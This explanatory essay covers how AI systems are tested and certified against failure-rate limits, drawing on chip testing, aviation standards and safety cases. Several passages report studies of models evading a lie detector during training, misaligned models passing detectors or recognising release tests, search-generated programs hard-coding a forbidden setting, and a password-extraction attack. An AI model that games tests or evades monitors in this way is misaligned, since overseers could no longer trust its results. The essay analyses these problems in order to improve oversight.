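Watts and Sokol's experiments show the effect. In one, GPT-3.5 played a customer-service agent that had to keep a password secret, and a certain attack extracted it in 11 of 50 attempts. Six AI checkers then voted on each reply, and the system wrote a new one if too few approved. Of the 1,000 replies that it accepted, 32 were still unsafe. Watts and Sokol had predicted 2.2% on the assumption that all bad replies are equally likely to win approval, and 4.2% when they gave each reply its own approval rate. (They report that a reply needed four approvals, but the 2.2% matches a threshold of three.)

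The difference between the two assumptions grows as checkers are added, because the replies that survive many votes are the ones most checkers approve. Reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 41 times the resources of an unchecked reply if all bad replies were equally easy to catch, and 160 times if each had its own approval rate. Both figures are long extrapolations from 11 bad replies. The method can reach such rates only if some good reply is more likely to be approved than every bad one, and Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can guarantee this for all possible replies.

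A chip that tests itself has a similar weakness, because the test circuits come from the same production line as the circuits they test. Nakamura and colleagues give an example with a 90% yield and test circuits that take up 5% of the chip. The test covers 95% of faults when its own circuits work but only 40% when they are faulty, which raises the defect level from 5,254 to 5,569 per million. The increase is small because the test circuits usually work, but it can reach 150% for a new process with a low yield.

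Overlap between two screens is hard to measure because nobody sees the cases that both miss. Meta (2022) compared tests run during maintenance with brief tests run alongside normal work. Of the silent corruption cases that were detected, the maintenance tests alone found 23%, the brief tests alone found 7%, and both found the other 70%. The maintenance tests therefore missed 9% of the cases that the brief tests found (7 of every 77), and the brief tests missed 25% of the cases that the maintenance tests found. If the misses were independent, about 2% of all cases would escape both.

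That estimate is probably too low. A fault that appears only with data that neither test uses escapes both, so the calculation omits it. Mitra and colleagues also mention cases where chipmakers and their customers used tests that were too similar, which made escapes harder to estimate. Meta later built a third tool, Hardware Sentinel, which runs no tests and looks for suspicious patterns in software errors. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperformed the test-based methods by 41%.

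### Accepting or rejecting a whole model

Suppose a release test passes 10% of bad models and 95% of good ones. If a share *b* of the candidates is bad, the share of released models that are bad is

0.10*b* / [0.10*b* + 0.95(1 − *b*)].

| Bad models among the candidates | Bad models among those released |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 49% |

As in the Williams-Brown formula, the result depends on both the test and the quality before testing. A chipmaker can measure its yield on thousands of wafers, but an AI developer has few candidates and no certain way to tell which are bad. The pass rate of 10% also has to include bad models that pass because they recognize the test.

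A developer whose model fails will probably train another. If each new model is a fresh draw from the same mixture of good and bad, retrying doesn't change the figures in the table. But a developer's attempts usually have a lot in common. Suppose half of all developers have a recipe that always produces good models and the rest have one that always produces bad models. If each developer makes one attempt, 9.5% of the released models are bad. If each keeps retraining until a model passes, every developer eventually releases one, and half of the released models are bad. The number of attempts is therefore important evidence of whether a model is bad. In this example, a model that passes on the second attempt has a 65% chance of being bad.

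### Selecting for a pass

Screening works less well if the developer uses the test result to shape the next model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) compares two ways to use a test for misalignment, where a misaligned model is one whose aims differ from those its developer intended. In its example, 90% of training ideas produce misaligned models, and the test is right 90% of the time on both aligned and misaligned models. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, MacDermott expects only about 10% to be aligned, the same as with no test. The example assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model can get it past the test, and that training will tend to produce that change before it makes the model aligned.

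MacDermott concludes that developers should use such detectors to validate models but not to train them. A commenter objected that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, since alignment may be easy enough that many work or so hard that almost none do. MacDermott agreed that the argument matters only if some ideas work and others don't. The test also has to be fairly good. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, discarding the models that fail raises the aligned share to only about 2%.

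Real developers do something in between, because they look at test scores when they decide what to try next. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examined programs that language models wrote and that an automated search kept if they scored well. One task's rules prohibited building a certain setting into the program. The winning program read the setting when it ran, as the rules required, but then switched to code written for that specific value. In eight of the nine clearest cases of this kind, the program ran slower on a configuration held back from the search than the program the search had started from. All eight still gave correct results there, so a check of correctness alone would have passed them.

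Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. Their scoring scheme gave 1 point for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the detector missed and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share *c* of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − *c*) − *c* = 2 − 3*c*,

which is less than the truth earns once *c* exceeds one-third. A model that learns which lies get past the detector, however, earns 2 points every time.

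When the model wrote its own answers during training and could explore, it sometimes learned to evade the detector and lied in over 85% of its answers. It became honest instead when the detector was accurate enough or the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong enough. Training on a fixed set of answers, which leaves less room to explore, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. The detector read the internal activity of the original model, not the one in training, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to hide lies in its own internal activity.

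Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends research on this kind of training in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, and that nobody has shown that measures based on a model's internals are worse than those based on its answers. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so a detector can work even if it can be fooled, as long as fooling it is harder than behaving well. Nanda is more worried about developers who keep updating the detector during training, because the model may then become unreadable to any detector. If the detector stays fixed, developers can probably train a new one afterward to check the model.

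Critics reply that developers need a test that isn't used in training, since otherwise they can't tell good behavior from well-hidden bad behavior. Nanda answers that tools for reading models' internals are not yet reliable enough to serve as that test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve. This works only if the reserved measure can catch bad behavior that the measures used in training miss.

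Developers also need to know how well a detector works on models trained against it. A red team can train such models as a test, but *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that red teams usually have far less computing power and data than the developers of leading models. A detector that withstands the red team may still fail when a leading developer trains a model against it.

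## How should an acceptable failure rate be set and written down?

A test can support a decision to release a product only if someone has stated in advance how much failure is acceptable. Aviation has long had such limits. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, links the permitted rate of a failure to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
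|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ |

These figures are averages over all the hours that every airplane of a type will fly. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure as a budget. If all the systems of a large aircraft together may cause at most one accident in 10 million hours, and 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, then each condition may occur at most once in a billion hours.

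Besides meeting the permitted rate, an aircraft must be designed so that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. The FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure. Aviation thus uses a mixed claim, as chip designers do. Where the FAA can't work out a probability, as with equipment for emergency evacuations, it requires particular design features instead. The outside events that aircraft makers must consider do not include sabotage, so the permitted rates are no guide to deliberate attacks.

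Other industries use safety integrity levels, which rank how reliable a safety function must be. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) converts several of these schemes into approximate failure rates. IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, has four levels, from 10⁻⁵ failures per hour to 10⁻⁸. For systems that rarely have to act, it uses failures per use instead, from one in ten to one in 10,000. Carmakers choose a level based on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. Their strictest level covers an airbag that inflates by mistake, and their mildest covers the failure of both rear lights.

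### Do software errors have a rate?

Two major standards don't treat software errors this way. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, states that the likelihood of an error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures." MIL-STD-882E, the American military's safety standard, calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. According to a passage from it quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, most software is specific to one application, so engineers can't estimate its reliability from past data as they do for hardware.

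A hardware part breaks at an unpredictable time, and its maker can measure how often this happens by watching many copies. A software bug is present in every copy from the start. The FAA makes the same distinction by calling mistakes in requirements, design or implementation "errors" instead of failures. It expects manufacturers to find these errors through development assurance, a planned series of checks.

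The case for a failure rate is that a bug does harm only when an input triggers it, and inputs arrive more or less at random. The Pentium's faulty table was a design error, yet it had a measurable failure rate of about one in 9 billion random divisions.

The case for setting a failure rate is stronger for language models than for ordinary software. A model's outputs are random, and a tester can run the actual model millions of times instead of relying on data from other programs. The alternative, development assurance, is also weaker for language models because it depends on engineers being able to trace each requirement into the design. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of advanced AI have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic. They can document every step of training and still not know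 exactly what it produced.

### From a year of use to a single query

Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day and its developer will accept one expected severe failure a year. The limit per query is then

*p* = 1/(365 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹².

By the rule of three, supporting that limit by sampling alone would take about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, which is as many queries as the service answers in three years. At the price Broadwater paid for short answers, the tests would cost about $92 million.

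If one failure is expected per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%. To have a 95% chance of no failures in a year, the developer would have to lower the limit to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. If the developer instead divided the original budget equally among 100 kinds of severe failure, as aviation does, the limit for each kind would be 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The result also depends on whether the limit protects each person or the whole population. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. If someone sends ten queries a day, or 3,650 a year, and every severe failure is fatal, this limit allows 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe failures per query, a hundred times the rate from the first calculation. But with 100 million such users, the service could cause 100 deaths a year. Regulators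 often add a societal limit for single events that kill many people, which is relevant to AI because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

### Severity, limits on use and safeguards

Few failures are severe enough to need such a low rate. The next table divides failures of the same service into four invented classes.

| Class | Failures the developer accepts | Limit per query | Clean tests for 95% confidence |
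|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 1 million a day | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Moderate | 1,000 a day | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Serious | 1 a day | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| Severe | 1 a year | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 trillion |

A developer can make the last row easier to meet by restricting what the model may do. If only one query in 1,000 can reach a tool capable of severe harm, the limit for those queries rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, and 1.1 billion clean tests are enough. Lohn gives the similar example of a company that keeps its self-driving cars in sunny, dry places. A human who can step in also helps. In the carmakers' scheme, a hazard at the strictest level drops by one level if drivers can normally control it.

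A guard that checks the model's actions can relax the limit further. Suppose it misses one severe failure in 1,000, the second-strictest level per use in IEC 61508. The model itself may then fail on up to 2.7 in a million of the risky queries. Showing this takes 1.1 million tests of the model without a failure, and about 3,000 failures that are all caught by the guard. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the two together hold with at least 90% confidence.

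The restriction and the guard reduce the number of tests by a factor of about a million, but the guard's contribution depends on which failures it misses. If 1% of the model's severe failures are of a kind the guard never catches, the model's limit falls from 2.7 in a million to 0.25 in a million. Testers may not notice this gap, because they will rarely have 3,000 genuine failures and will have to plant or provoke most of them. The standard carmakers use gives such combinations credit for only a small part of the theoretical gain. According to Lohn, two independent parts that each meet the level for about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour can together meet the level for 10⁻⁸, whereas multiplying the two rates would suggest 10⁻¹⁴.

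### A sample specification

Here is an invented specification in the mixed form that chip designers use. An online shop wants an AI agent to handle a million customer conversations a month and issue refunds. The shop can afford to lose $20,000 a month to wrongful refunds. If no refund can exceed $200, that budget covers 100 wrongful refunds, or one in 10,000 conversations.

| Item | Specification |
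|---|---|
| Failure | The agent issues a refund that the shop's written policy does not allow |
| Unit | One conversation, from the first message to the last |
| Conditions without exception | For every input and setting, the agent can issue only one refund per conversation, of at most $200, to the account that paid |
| Promised rate | At most one failure in 10,000 conversations at each of the two permitted temperature settings |
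| Distribution | The mix of conversations that the shop recorded over the previous 90 days |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Evidence | A proof that the payment software enforces the conditions, and 170,000 independent test conversations at each setting, with no more than ten failures at either |
| Events that void the certificate | Any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the payment software; any breach of the conditions; a doubling in the share of customers who ask for refunds; more than 120 confirmed failures in a month |

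The conditions without exception apply to the payment software, which is small enough for engineers to verify. They hold for attackers and for requests that nobody foresaw. The promised rate applies to ordinary use. For each permitted setting *s*, it requires

P(failure | *s*) ≤ 10⁻⁴,

where the probability covers both the conversations and the model's random draws. The specification bounds the settings instead of averaging over them, as chip designers do with voltage and temperature.

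The evidence can include up to ten failures, so a model whose failure rate is a third of the limit passes at both settings about 94% of the time. The threshold of 120 failures a month also allows for chance. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would average 100 failures a month and exceed 120 in about 2% of months.

The distribution is the weakest part of the specification. A recorded customer can't respond to a new agent's replies, so testers would have to simulate customers, and real ones may behave differently. The events that void the certificate limit how long such an error can last. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar clause in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their example allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt a model and in the software around it. Once improvement exceeds that, the developer has to justify the system's safety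 again.

### What companies and laws require

AI developers publish measured failure rates, such as the 0.17% of o1's answers that a monitor flagged for deception, but a measured rate doesn't set a limit on acceptable failures. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

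Some of the policies put numbers on the severity of harm. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Other thresholds refer to a "meaningful uplift" in someone's ability to make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls this the right concern but says the phrase is too vague to enforce consistently.

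The laws mostly rely on these policies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets certain criteria. The code also calls on them to model large-scale risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Writing a numerical limit into a framework makes violations easier to prove, which may discourage developers from including one.

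Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes duties to publish a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes annual independent audits, starting in 2028. These accounts give figures for deadlines, fines and company sizes but not for failure rates, so an auditor can check a failure rate against a limit only if the framework states that limit.

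### Should risk have a numerical limit?

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. They see several advantages in risk thresholds. Companies can compare different dangers in the same units, so they are less likely to spend heavily on one and neglect another. A limit set in advance makes it harder to decide afterward that whatever risk remains is acceptable. Risk thresholds also leave developers free to find better safeguards.

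The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few accidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, depending on industry and country. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies should use them mainly to help set capability thresholds.

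Failure rates avoid part of this objection. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal that breaks the probability of harm into three factors:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse).

A developer can measure how often a model gives dangerous help, but tests of the model do not measure the other two factors, which depend on who wants to cause harm and how well society can stop them. A developer could therefore know the exact failure rate for help with biological weapons and still not know the risk. The shop can set its limit easily because it knows what a wrongful refund costs.

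Later papers have not settled the matter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that estimates for rare or new catastrophes involve debatable assumptions but argues that capability tests do not necessarily replace such estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds. It also criticizes the growing use of marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If a standard allowed each new model to be 5% riskier than the last, 20 releases could all meet it and still raise the risk to about 2.7 times its original level.

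Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm requirements with estimates of probability. A nuclear plant must be able to withstand a fixed list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions, and its engineers also estimate the probability of thousands of other sequences of events. These estimates gained importance after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that the fixed lists did not include. Touzet and colleagues want both firm requirements and probability estimates for AI. They acknowledge that firm guarantees are hard to give for models that nobody fully understands, and call for research into systems that developers can verify.

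### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues list four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise. An objective can be numerical. In their example, a system is unacceptable if its probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 10⁻⁷ or more per year.

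*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability in such an objective from confidence in the argument for it. The paper examines a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, and all of them must be right. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each part needs about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 100 independent parts, each would need 99.95%. Using several different arguments for the same claim might lower the confidence each part needs.

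Doubt about a safety argument can affect the overall risk far more than the chosen limit does. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁷. If the probability would be one in 1,000 were the argument wrong, the overall probability is about 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 500 times the limit. Halving the doubt to 2.5% would roughly halve that probability, while tightening the limit to 10⁻⁹ with the same doubt would barely change it.

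The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for advanced AI concern only the decision to deploy a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. They warn of "paper safety," in which a safety case is merely used to approve a decision the company has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired.

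Touzet and colleagues describe a related worry raised by Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them, so Leveson suggests that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. For the shop's agent, this would mean paying a separate team to look for conversations that lead to wrongful refunds, including conversations unlike any in the past 90 days.
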